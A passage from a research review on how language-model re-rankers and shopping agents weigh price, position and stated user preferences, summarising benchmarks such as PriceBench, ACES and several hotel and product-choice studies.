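Nearly all the general-purpose models in these two comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better. Results in English may also overstate how well a system follows instructions in other languages. *mFollowIR* (2025), a multilingual successor to FollowIR, found that English-based models trained on instructions performed well with English queries over foreign-language documents, but notably worse when the queries were also in the foreign language.

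### Reversing the request

A re-ranker that follows instructions should return opposite orders for "cheapest first" and "most expensive first". In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) tested a similar reversal by having five models rank the four answers to 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions from most to least preferred, and then from least to most preferred. The second ranking was the exact reverse of the first in only 28% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4o, with the other three models in between. Random rankings would be exact reverses about 4% of the time.

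The top choice was more stable than the rest of the list. It matched in 61% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4o.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a request like "cheapest". Prices have a definite order, but an exam question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and there is often no good reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. The experiment, which is also two years old, therefore shows more about how models handle an unclear ranking than about whether they can sort numbers.

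The same researchers removed one of the four answers and checked whether the other three kept their relative order. The order often changed, especially when the removed answer was the correct one. If the same happens with hotels, removing Elm from the list could change whether Birch ranks above Cedar. Comparing two instructions on slightly different lists would then mix up the effect of the instruction with the effect of the change in the list.

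### Position bias

Zhao, Wang and Peng showed five models two answers at a time, then swapped the order of the answers. The preferred answer changed in 17–33% of pairs, depending on the model. GPT-4o was the least consistent.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026), an earlier paper by Bito, Ren and He, traces this sensitivity to the design of the models. Under causal attention, a model processes each word using only the words before it. In a listwise prompt, it therefore processes the first hotel without information about the other four, and the fifth with information about all the others. Positional encodings, which tell the model where each word is in the text, also link a hotel's score to its place in the list.

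*ResRank* (2026) tested a listwise re-ranker with candidates in the retriever's order, in reverse and at random. The retriever's order gave the best results and the reverse the worst. The paper argues that virtually all listwise re-rankers with causal attention are sensitive to order in this way, but that retrievers reduce the problem in practice because they already put relevant items near the top. This helps less when a user has a particular preference. For example, a hotel search engine's default order may have little to do with reviews or distance, so a model that relies on it could favor the wrong hotels for a user who cares about either.

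Bito and colleagues measured the problem in more detail in their August 2026 study. They gave three small open models lists of films or books to rank, and showed each list in 20 different orders. They took the rankings from the probabilities that the model assigned to each item's label, which removes random variation, so every change in the output came from the change in order. They then calculated three scores:

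- **Pairwise instability** divides the input list into regions, such as top, middle and bottom. Suppose Birch outranks Dogwood every time Birch starts near the top and Dogwood near the bottom, but only 40% of the time when their places are exchanged. The gap, 0.6, is the instability for that pair if no other combination of regions gives a more extreme result.
- **Global inconsistency** looks for the single ranking that best fits all 20 results, and measures the share of pairwise preferences that contradict it.
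- **Output consistency** is the average rank correlation between the 20 rankings, which is 1 if they are all identical.

With lists of 25 items, pairwise instability ran from 0.39 to 0.54. These values look high partly because the score takes the most extreme gap for each pair. With three regions there are nine combinations, so each percentage is based on only about two rankings, and a single reversal can change it a lot. The score is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the probability that a preference will flip.

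Between 10% and 14% of pairwise preferences contradicted the best-fitting ranking. Output consistency was between 0.58 and 0.70, so two rankings of the same 25 items disagreed on about 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs.

One correction method, adapted from a technique called STELLA, was the best at getting a relevant item into the top five for all three models and both datasets. But its rankings from different input orders were nearly unrelated, with correlations below 0.13. Averaging three shuffled runs raised the correlation to 0.72–0.80, so input order still had some effect.

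The bias can also favor items later in the list. In Bito and colleagues' film rankings, Llama-3.2-3B promoted items from later positions more often than items from early ones.

Many systems give slightly different answers to an identical prompt, so Lyu and Xia repeated their recommendation prompts both unchanged and with the candidates rearranged. Rearrangement affected both re-rankers they checked. The average effect seemed to shrink as the lists grew longer, but they warn against reading this as greater robustness, because in longer lists the product the user had actually chosen was more often outside the top ten in every order, and such cases count as no change.

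### Models that always take the first option

In its extreme form, position bias leaves no preferences to measure. Kireyev found five models in PriceBench that nearly always booked whichever hotel came first:

| Model | Share of picks that went to the first-shown hotel |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% |

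A model that always picks the first hotel listed would book the $281 Kimpton over the $148 voco whenever the Kimpton came first, even if the Kimpton cost $600. Its bookings therefore don't show how it weighs price.

The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models are a less clear case because they picked the other hotel about one time in eight. Those exceptions leaned slightly toward lower prices, with a price weight of about −0.57. Kireyev still excluded both models because the attributes explained very little of their behavior. The price preference appeared only when the models departed from their habit, so it is a poor guide to how they would choose without it.

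All five models gave valid replies to every two-hotel task, so they were not failing to understand the answer format. Kireyev also added randomness to their answers, in case the usual setting had hidden a weaker preference. Four models still chose the first hotel at least 89% of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52%, but its choices became close to random instead of depending on the hotels.

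The tendency to pick the first option weakens with longer lists but doesn't disappear. With five hotels, Llama 3.1 8B picked the first one 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Most of the models whose choices did depend on the hotels picked the first one only 2–10% of the time, so they may have had a milder bias against it.

All five are small open models, but small size alone does not explain the result, because Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B are also small and responded to the hotels' attributes. No large commercial model in PriceBench behaved this way, so the problem matters most for companies that run a small model to save money. They can easily check for it by reordering the options in a few lists.

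### Changing one field: the recency experiment

Re-rankers can also respond to information that the instruction never mentions. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) gave different models the same sets of eight documents and found that one model tended to select varied documents while another selected more repetitive ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) isolated one such influence by adding false publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages. Their instructions were to rank the passages by relevance to a search query, with no mention of dates. A researcher could test the influence of price the same way, by changing a hotel's price and leaving the rest of its card alone.

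In the first of their two experiments, the researchers had seven models rank 100 passages for each query. They then dated the passages one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had each model rank the list again. One passage moved 95 places. The average year in the top ten rose by 0.8 years for the least affected model on one set of queries, and by 4.8 years for the most affected model on the other.

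Some of this movement is probably position bias or noise. The top ten began with the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership, even a random one, would make it look newer. The second ranking also started from a different input order, because the models received their own earlier output instead of the search engine's list. Even the largest shift was only about 5% of the 90 years that sorting purely by date would have produced. Places 11 to 20 provide slightly better evidence because they could have become older or newer. They became newer for all seven models, though by less than a year.

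The second experiment is cleaner. Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and had four open models choose between them. They then gave the chosen passage a date in 1980 and the other a date in 2025, and kept the two in the same positions. The models switched to the newer passage in these shares of pairs:

| Model | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 25.2% |
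| LLaMA3-70B | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% |

Larger models were steadier within each family, but the small Qwen model was steadier than the large LLaMA one. Even this experiment lacks a control, since adding any text might change a close decision. Giving both passages the same date, or giving the newer date to the passage the model already preferred, would show how many reversals happen for reasons other than recency.

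A price version of the test can include those controls from the start. Under "best reviewed, price does not matter", Birch belongs in third place among the five invented hotels whether it costs $140 or $280. It can move up or down from there, unlike Dogwood, which is already first. The researcher would have the model rank the list with Birch at each price, then repeat the rankings with nothing changed. If Birch climbs when its price falls and drops when its price rises, by more than it moves in the unchanged repeats, price is affecting a ranking it should not affect.

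### Preferences stated earlier in a conversation

The experiments so far put the instruction right next to the list. A customer talking to a travel assistant might instead say "I don't mind what it costs" at the start, discuss flights and restaurants for a while, and only then ask for a hotel.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PrefEval benchmark to test this. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, each with a user's preference and a later question, separated by unrelated conversation. Each preference is expressed in three ways. The questions are chosen so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, one user dislikes jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans.

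When models had to write a recommendation, most followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of conversation, or about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On restaurant questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each followed it 7% of the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview 50%. A reminder to consider the user's preferences raised all three scores sharply. The usual error was a generic answer that did not take the preference into account.

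These results come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current assistants forget. The benchmark's multiple-choice version is closer to re-ranking, because the model selects from given options, and models failed much less often on it. Six models chose the one suitable option out of four 85–95% of the time when the preference came just before the question, and 42–74% of the time when 3,000 tokens of other conversation came in between.

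A price experiment should also hold constant the distance between the instruction and the list. A model that loses track of "I don't mind what it costs" will fall back on its default price preference. If that default favors cheap hotels, the result will look like a cost bias, even though the same model might have followed the instruction had it appeared beside the list.

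## Do models favour cheaper options when price is not mentioned?

Most language models that researchers have tested favour cheaper items when the user doesn't mention price. The models vary widely in how much quality they would give up to save money, and three recent ones hardly responded to price at all. This default preference is the baseline for judging whether telling a model that "price does not matter" has any effect, and is not itself a cost bias.

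### Hotel bookings

The widest comparison is PriceBench. Kireyev took 179 real New York hotels from four travel websites, with one to five stars, in 36 neighborhoods and at $45 to $1,650 a night. Kireyev combined them into 3,600 tasks: 450 pairs, each appearing four times, and 300 sets of three, each appearing six times. Each hotel kept the same stars, neighborhood, chain and amenities, but its price, room type, reviews, cancellation terms and breakfast changed between appearances, within realistic limits for that hotel. Kireyev told the model only that it was booking a one-night stay and had to choose one option.

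Kireyev gave these tasks to 28 models from eight providers. Five nearly always chose the first hotel, which left 23 whose preferences could be estimated. Of those, 21 were clearly less likely to book a hotel when its price was higher. The other two, Gemma3 1B and Phi-2, were affected by almost nothing on the hotel cards.

The table shows nine of the 21, based on their choices between pairs. The third column is derived from the price weight, assuming the two hotels are equally attractive apart from price.

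| Model | Price weight | Chance of booking the cheaper hotel if the other costs 25% more | Willingness to pay for one review point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | 83% | $107 |
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | 78% | $68 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −5.68 | 78% | $119 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | 74% | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | 73% | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | 63% | $500 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.59 | 59% | $127 |
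| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | 54% | $1,071 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −0.40 | 52% | $511 |

The last column is the better guide to a model's preferences because it does not depend on decisiveness. Even models from one company can differ a lot. The smallest GPT-5.4 model's willingness to pay for a review point is almost five times that of the largest. Kireyev could estimate willingness to pay reliably for 20 models. Those at the top and bottom of the ranking clearly differ, but it is often unclear whether adjacent models do.

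These differences affect what the user pays. On the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Some of that gap could come from Phi-4 Mini choosing less consistently, but even among the most decisive models, averages ranged from $247 to $346.

Kireyev's ten price bands show where on the price scale each model's preference falls. For GPT-5.4 and Gemma3 27B, it fell fairly steadily as price rose. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference fell fastest among the cheaper hotels and then leveled off. For Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B, price made little difference up to about $200, above which preference dropped. Among the five invented hotels, a model like these last two would treat Alder ($95), Birch ($140) and Cedar ($185) alike on price and mark down only Dogwood and Elm. Because such a model avoids expensive hotels but doesn't seek out cheap ones, a test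 using only budget hotels would find no price bias.

### Other formats and longer lists

The main PriceBench prompt asked for a single letter. When Kireyev let five models reason in writing first, all five became less willing to pay for reviews:

| Model | Letter only | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $147 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $281 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $176 |
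| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $56 |
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $37 |

The drop for GPT-5.4 Mini is within the margin of error, but the overall pattern means that results from single-letter replies may understate how much a re-ranker that reasons before answering favours cheaper items. The ranking of the models also changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between the two columns, compared with at least 0.89 for the other formats Kireyev tried.

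Making the price more prominent had no consistent effect. Moving it to the top of each hotel's card raised Gemma2 9B's willingness to pay for a review point from $70 to $98 but lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's from $212 to $173.

Longer lists more closely resemble a re-ranker's input. Going from two hotels to three barely changed the ranking of models by price sensitivity (a rank correlation of 0.88). With five hotels, the gap between models narrowed. Gemma2 9B's price weight went from −5.71 to −3.49, while Qwen3 4B's went from −1.59 to −2.61.

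Given two hotels, Llama 3.1 8B nearly always booked the first. Its price weight went from about −0.57 with pairs to −1.81 with five hotels. A test on pairs can therefore miss a preference for cheaper options that appears with longer lists. Re-rankers often order 20 items or more, and PriceBench has no lists that long.

### Comparison with human bookers

Shoppers normally put a negative weight on price, so it helps to know whether models weight price more heavily than people do. Kireyev converted results from published hotel studies into the dollar value of one review point, on a ten-point scale, for a room at $250 a night. Studies of how posted room prices move with review scores gave about $2 to $22. Studies of actual bookings gave zero to about $30, or $61 when the ratings from two platforms were added together. The values for the 20 models ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269.

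By this measure, all the models pay more for good reviews than people do, even Gemma2 9B, which pays the least. If the models had a general preference for cheap items, we would expect them to pay less than people.

The comparison is rough, however. The human studies measured different things, and a room's market price depends on supply as well as on what guests would pay. People were also spending their own money. Kireyev did not collect human choices on the PriceBench tasks. The result also depends on the format, because Gemma2 9B ($37) and Qwen3 4B ($56) fall inside the human range when they reason in writing first. It is safer to conclude that PriceBench gives no sign of models being unusually stingy than to conclude that they are extravagant.

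### Eight products in a mock shop

ACES, a mock online shop built by Allouah and colleagues, has eight product categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The model receives a screenshot and a default prompt that states no requirements, and it explains its reasoning before choosing.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and changed every price, rating and review count. A typical price rose or fell by up to about a third. They later repeated the experiment with the screenshot replaced by a plain text list, which is closer to what a re-ranker reads.

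| Model | Price weight, screenshot | Price weight, text list | Price rise that 0.1 extra stars would offset, screenshot | Same, text list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.62 | −2.58 | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.61 | −2.37 | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.19 | −2.52 | 28% | 25% |

All three models preferred cheaper products. For a product with a small share of sales, a price weight of −1.6 means that a 1% price rise reduces the number of buyers by about 1.6%. Allouah and colleagues note that the models respond to price in broadly the same way as human shoppers.

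The text list made every price weight more negative, but it also raised the rating weights, so the price weights alone don't show a stronger preference for cheap products. Claude Sonnet 4's price weight grew by 59% while its rating weight nearly doubled, which means a better rating offset a larger price rise when it chose from text. The other two models responded more strongly to both price and rating, but their trade-offs between the two barely changed.

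Other features of the page could outweigh price. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% with GPT-4.1, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge offset an increase of between 65% and 138%. A model that clearly favours low prices can therefore still often buy an expensive product if the shop puts it in a good position on the page.

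### One cheaper item among eight identical ones

Allouah and colleagues also ran a much simpler test, in which all eight products were identical except that one cost slightly less. The model still had no instruction about price, but there was no reason to choose any of the other seven. The table shows how often each model failed to pick the cheaper one. Random choice would fail 87.5% of the time.

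| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

These failures count against the idea that models simply take the cheapest item. A model that did so and read the prices correctly would always pick the discounted lamp over seven $20 lamps, whether it was priced at $19.80 or $10. GPT-4.1 missed the 1% discount about one time in 11, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed even a 10% discount about one time in three.

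The models worked from screenshots, so their choices are a fair test of the rule only if they read the prices correctly. Allouah and colleagues examined the explanations for the failures. In some, the model treated all eight products as identical and so missed the discount. In others, it identified the cheapest product but chose a different one. Some of these explanations gave no reason for the choice, while others cited a preference for the "standard" price, a possible display error or outdated listing, or a saving too small to matter. Only the failures in which the model identified the cheapest product are good evidence against the rule.

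The newest models in the table almost always chose the cheapest item when the products were otherwise identical, yet they readily paid more for a better rating in the main experiment. Based on Claude Sonnet 4's price weight of −1.62, a 1% discount should raise a product's chance of selection from 12.5% to just 12.7%, but the model chose the discounted product 99.5% of the time. The prediction fails because the weight comes from choices among products that differed in many ways, some of them not in the equation, while the products in this test differed only in price. A model can therefore almost always use price to break ties and still give it only moderate weight against quality.

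### When ratings are equal

An experiment with more models supports this distinction. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a working copy of an online store. Each model had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The prices in each pair differed by no more than 50%, and the ratings by no more than 10 percentage points. The experiment used one set of 50 pairs in which ratings could differ and another in which they were equal.

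The figures below are in percentage points. Those in the price columns are the chance of choosing the cheaper product minus the chance of choosing the more expensive one, so 93 means the model chose the cheaper product about 97% of the time.

| Chooser | Effect of a higher rating | Effect of a lower price | Effect of a lower price when ratings are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
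| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 (not significant) | −6.4 (not significant) |
| People | 5.0 (not significant) | 9.4 (not significant) | Not tested |

Thirteen of the 17 models significantly preferred the cheaper product when ratings could differ, and for most of them the preference was much stronger when ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues suggest that these models compare ratings first, then use price if ratings don't decide the choice. However, the products differed between the two conditions, which may account for some of the change. Claude Sonnet 4 also doesn't fit the pattern.

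A further check confirmed that price itself caused the preference for cheaper products. The researchers changed the web pages so that both products in each equally rated pair showed the same price. If something else about the cheaper products, such as a plainer description, had caused the preference, the models should have kept choosing them. None of the 17 models showed a significant preference for the originally cheaper product.

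Thirty people who chose between the first set of pairs responded much less to both ratings and prices than most models did. Fifteen of the 17 models responded more strongly to a higher rating than to a lower price. The estimates for people point the other way, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive. As with PriceBench, the clearest difference is that models choose more consistently than people, not that they give more weight to saving money.

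### Models that read the price and ignore it

The models in these three studies are all at least a generation old. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) tested three recent models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and found almost no default preference for cheaper or more expensive options.

The models saw pictures of a store shelf holding 12 products from one category, each marked with a letter and a price tag. The prompt asked for a product from that category and did not mention price. Each product's price varied between pictures and was 0.8, 1 or 1.25 times its normal price. The researchers estimated the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in how often a model chose a product for each 1% rise in its price. For comparison, they cite a collection of 1,851 estimates from human shoppers that average −2.62.

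| Model | No mention of price | Shopper on a tight budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +0.08 | −2.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.05 | −2.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.36 | −5.64 |

With no mention of price, the models chose a product about as often at its highest price as at its lowest, or slightly more often. They could read the price tags, since they answered correctly on 99–100% of shelves when Kim and colleagues asked which product carried a given price. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, all three models chose cheaper products much more often.

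The shelf task and PriceBench differ too much to show whether newer models have lost the preference for cheaper options. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the stronger price weights in PriceBench, and its successor showed no such preference in the shelf task. But shelf prices varied by a factor of about 1.6 at most for any one product, while two New York hotels can differ by hundreds of dollars. The shelf also showed familiar packaging and no review scores, which may have led the models to choose by brand.

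Pictures can't be the whole explanation, since Allouah and colleagues used screenshots and did find a lean. But they also prompted the model to identify every product's attributes and explain its criteria, which may have drawn attention to price. Running the shelf models on PriceBench would show whether the difference comes from the models or the task.

### Ranking 13 routes

In all the experiments so far, the model picked a single option. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o rank a complete list of 13 driving routes, which makes this the closest of these experiments to re-ranking. The routes differed in cost, travel time and whether there would be trucks on the road. The researchers borrowed the design from an earlier study of human drivers, so they could compare GPT-4o with the drivers.

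They treated each ranking as a series of 12 picks, using the method described earlier for full rankings, and estimated one weight for cost and one for time. Dividing the time weight by the cost weight gives the value of travel time, which is how much the model would pay to save an hour. On the original list, GPT-4o's average was $7.92 an hour, compared with $6.02 to $10.56 in the human study after adjusting for inflation.

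Three of the routes, all with trucks, show what this means for a ranking:

| Route | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free | 40 minutes |
| 5 | $0.35 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | $2.00 | 10 minutes |

At $7.92 an hour, ten minutes are worth $1.32. Route 5 ranks above route 1 because it saves $2.64 worth of time for 35 cents. Route 8 also ranks above route 1, since it saves $3.96 worth of time for $2.00. It ranks below route 5 because saving the extra ten minutes costs another $1.65, more than the $1.32 they are worth. This gives the order 5, 8, 1, with the free route last. GPT-4o considered cost but did not sort the routes by it.

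GPT-4o's match with human drivers depends on the benchmark used. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their human benchmark is lower than typical estimates, including the one the US Department of Transportation recommends. Against a higher benchmark, GPT-4o would seem reluctant to pay for speed.

GPT-4o's valuation of time also depended heavily on the prices in the list. The researchers made other versions of the list with higher costs and the same travel times. Their regression results imply that GPT-4o valued an hour at about $9 with the original prices and $47 with the highest ones for the same traveler, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earned $35 an hour and was traveling on business. People's valuations also rise with the prices they are shown, but a fivefold difference means that neither figure is a fixed property of the model. GPT-4o seems to have judged each cost partly against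 the others on the list. A re-ranker that does the same could treat a $50 difference as large among budget hotels but trivial among luxury ones.

Every prompt gave the traveler's wage, which hints at what the person can afford, so the result is not a pure measure of the default lean toward cheaper options. The wage had a modest effect. On the original list, raising it from $15 to $50 an hour increased the value of an hour from $6.74 to $8.77, a weaker response than researchers usually find in people. The study also used the same weights for all 12 picks, so it can't show whether cost mattered more in the lower part of the ranking.

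### Shoppers who take advice from chatbots

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) found in an experiment that people who shopped with a chatbot's help spent more than people who used ordinary search. This seems to contradict the idea that models favour cheap products.

In a study by Zac and Gal, 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend. One group searched as usual. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. That version raised spending the most, by more than €1 on average. The products chatbot users bought had no better ratings than those the other participants bought.

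This measures the effect of a whole conversation on a human buyer, rather than how a model weighs price. The person made the final choice, and the groups saw different products. According to Zac and Gal, Amazon's search favors best sellers, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. If a chatbot suggests three branded T-shirts at €11, €12 and €14, its user may well spend more than someone looking at a page of €8 best sellers, even if the chatbot lists the cheapest first. The higher spending could come entirely from which products the chatbot found, which a re-ranker doesn't control.

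The persuasive language is a separate influence. The customized chatbot told one participant that a better shirt "might save you in the long run". A re-ranker that only returns an order can't use such language, but one that also explains its ranking might.

### One model can lean differently in different tasks

A single model's default preference on price can change with the task. GPT-4.1 Mini had the third-strongest price weight in PriceBench and was among the models that accepted the smallest price increases for better reviews. In the online store that Cherep and colleagues used, it showed no significant preference for the cheaper product, even when ratings were equal. GPT-4.1 Nano responded to price when booking hotels, but in the store it chose the first product it was shown about 94% of the time.

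Differences in method may explain some of this. The shopping agents had to move between browser tabs and keep notes, the price gaps were smaller, and many of the trials included sales messages. But real products also differ in these ways, so a company can't assume that a model will behave the same way with headphones as it does with hotels.

The evidence for a default preference for cheaper options is strongest for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which preferred cheaper products in both shopping experiments. GPT-5.4, Gemma2 9B and Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred cheaper hotels, while Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3 30B-A3B barely did. The three recent models that Kim and colleagues tested showed no preference for cheaper products on store shelves. Most of the tested models prefer the cheaper of two similar items, but many will choose a considerably more expensive item if it has a better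 rating, and some give price little weight until the user mentions it.

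## What happens when the user says quality matters more than price?

No published experiment appears to have tested cost bias directly by telling a re-ranker to favor quality over price and measuring whether cheaper items still move up the list. The claim that re-rankers have this bias therefore has little direct support. The closest evidence comes from one benchmark of shopping re-rankers and several experiments in which a model picks a single item. In most of these experiments, models choose more expensive items when the prompt suggests that the user cares about quality or comfort. Price usually still affects the choice, but how much varies greatly between models.

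### Re-rankers that put the cheaper product first

*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested re-rankers on pairs of products from Gensmo, a commercial shopping search engine. Part of the benchmark uses requests that state a budget, such as "affordable black womens pullover hoodie under $40". In 853 pairs, one product fits the budget and the other exceeds it, so the cheaper product should rank first. In another 449 pairs, both products fit the budget and a different attribute makes the more expensive one the right answer. A re-ranker that always put the cheaper product first would get all 853 right and all 449 wrong.

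The researchers started with Qwen3-Reranker, a family of open models from Alibaba, and trained it on shopping preferences supplied by other language models. The table shows how often the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ranked the wrong product first.

| Re-ranker | Wrongly favored the more expensive product (853 pairs) | Wrongly favored the cheaper product (449 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before shopping training | 32.6% | 17.4% |
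| 4B, after shopping training | 7.4% | 19.2% |
| 8B, before shopping training | 24.6% | 16.5% |
| 8B, after shopping training | 7.0% | 30.1% |

Both models erred more often toward the expensive product before the training and toward the cheap one afterwards. The larger model's errors in favor of cheaper products nearly doubled on the same 449 pairs, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the change. Two other open re-rankers, Jina-m0 and BGE-v2-m3, favor the expensive product instead, putting the over-budget option first in about two-thirds of the 853 pairs.

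These results show that a working re-ranker can rank a cheaper product above a better match. None of these shoppers asked for quality, though, so we can't tell from the results what happens when someone does. A budget limit or a word like "affordable" also gives the model some reason to favor low prices.

### Telling the model that the user will pay more

Cherep and colleagues told models that a user cared about quality, but the models picked one of two products instead of ranking a list. For six of their 17 models, they added a sentence about the user to the prompt, such as "The user is willing to pay more for a better product" or its opposite, "The user is on a tight budget". Another pair of sentences described a user who either values highly rated products or gives little weight to other customers' opinions.

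The stated preference dominated the models' choices, and other attributes lost most of their influence. Cherep and colleagues compare the effect to a switch rather than a gradual adjustment. When the prompt played down either price or ratings, the other mattered more.

This is evidence against a cost bias that persists whatever the user wants. However, the results appear only in a graph without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how much price still influenced the model's choices. The price gaps were also small, and a model that readily chooses a $30 option over a $20 one might be less likely to choose a $60 one.

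### A business traveller and a student

The most detailed evidence comes from *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a hotel study by Manon Reusens and three colleagues at the University of Antwerp. They described rooms by view, floor, access to the hotel club, free minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. These attributes combine into 480 different rooms, which the researchers randomly paired into 240 choices, using each room once. They told the model to decide on the user's behalf and answer only A or B.

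The researchers then fitted a separate logit model to each language model's answers under each prompt. Their equation is linear in price, so willingness to pay for a feature is the same at every price level.

They ran the 240 choices with no information about the user, and then with each of two user descriptions. One user was a business traveller whose company was "fully paying for everything" and who wanted the stay to be "as comfortable as possible". The other was a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". The table gives willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars, for three of the features. The figures for people come from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, which estimated values for all guests together and for leisure and business travellers separately.

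| Feature | Chooser | No information | Student (people: leisure) | Business traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | People | 437 | 411 | 513 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| | GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 849 | Always cheapest | 92,562 |
| Refundable booking | People | 122 | 115 | 144 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,616 | 414 | 3,604 |
| | GPT-4o | 712 | 370 | 1,073 |
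| | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 439 | Always cheapest | 11,609 |
| Harbor view | People | 771 | 726 | 906 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 511 | −22 | 800 |
| | GPT-4o | 116 | −20 | 304 |
| | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 264 | Always cheapest | 17,106 |

When given no information about the user, all three models would pay more than the hotel guests for club access and a refundable booking, but less for a harbor view. The rooms' listed features explained the models' choices well, with a fit of 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini on a scale from 0 (the features explain nothing) to 1 (they predict every choice).

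The comparison with people depends partly on wording. Adding a few lines about boats and sunsets to the description of the harbor view almost doubled Gemini's willingness to pay for it and more than quadrupled GPT-4o's and Llama's. For GPT-4o and Llama, the added lines increased it more than the business traveller's wish for comfort did. A hotel's marketing text can therefore matter more than information about the guest.

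Price should not count at all for the business traveller, because the company pays and wants comfort. The study reports willingness to pay for this prompt but not the underlying price weights. Willingness to pay is a feature's weight divided by the size of the price weight, so dividing the default figure by the business traveller's figure shows how much of price's default importance remained relative to that feature. For GPT-4o and club access, this is 1,349 / 12,730, or about 11%.

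| Model | Relative to club access | Relative to a refundable booking | Relative to a harbor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 45% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1% | 4% | 2% |

The price weight therefore did not reach zero for Llama or GPT-4o. Suppose two rooms are identical except that one has a harbor view and costs HK$400 more. GPT-4o's weights make the view worth HK$304, so they still favor the cheaper room. If a view is part of a comfortable stay, this preference is a cost bias. Ties between equally good rooms are unlikely to explain the remaining price weight, since only about two of 240 random pairs would match on everything except price.

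The exact size of the effect is uncertain, though, because GPT-4o's default value for the view was HK$116 with the rooms in one order and HK$365 with the order swapped. The business prompt also doesn't specify what comfort includes. Club access, which the prompt describes as including breakfast and evening cocktails, fits the word better than a refundable booking does. That may be why GPT-4o almost ignored price when the rooms differed in club access but not when they differed in cancellation terms.

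Price had almost no influence on Gemini's choices. Even a refundable booking had about seven times as much effect as the largest possible price difference, HK$1,600. Price could have decided only between rooms with the same or nearly the same features.

**The two descriptions** did not move every model equally far from its default:

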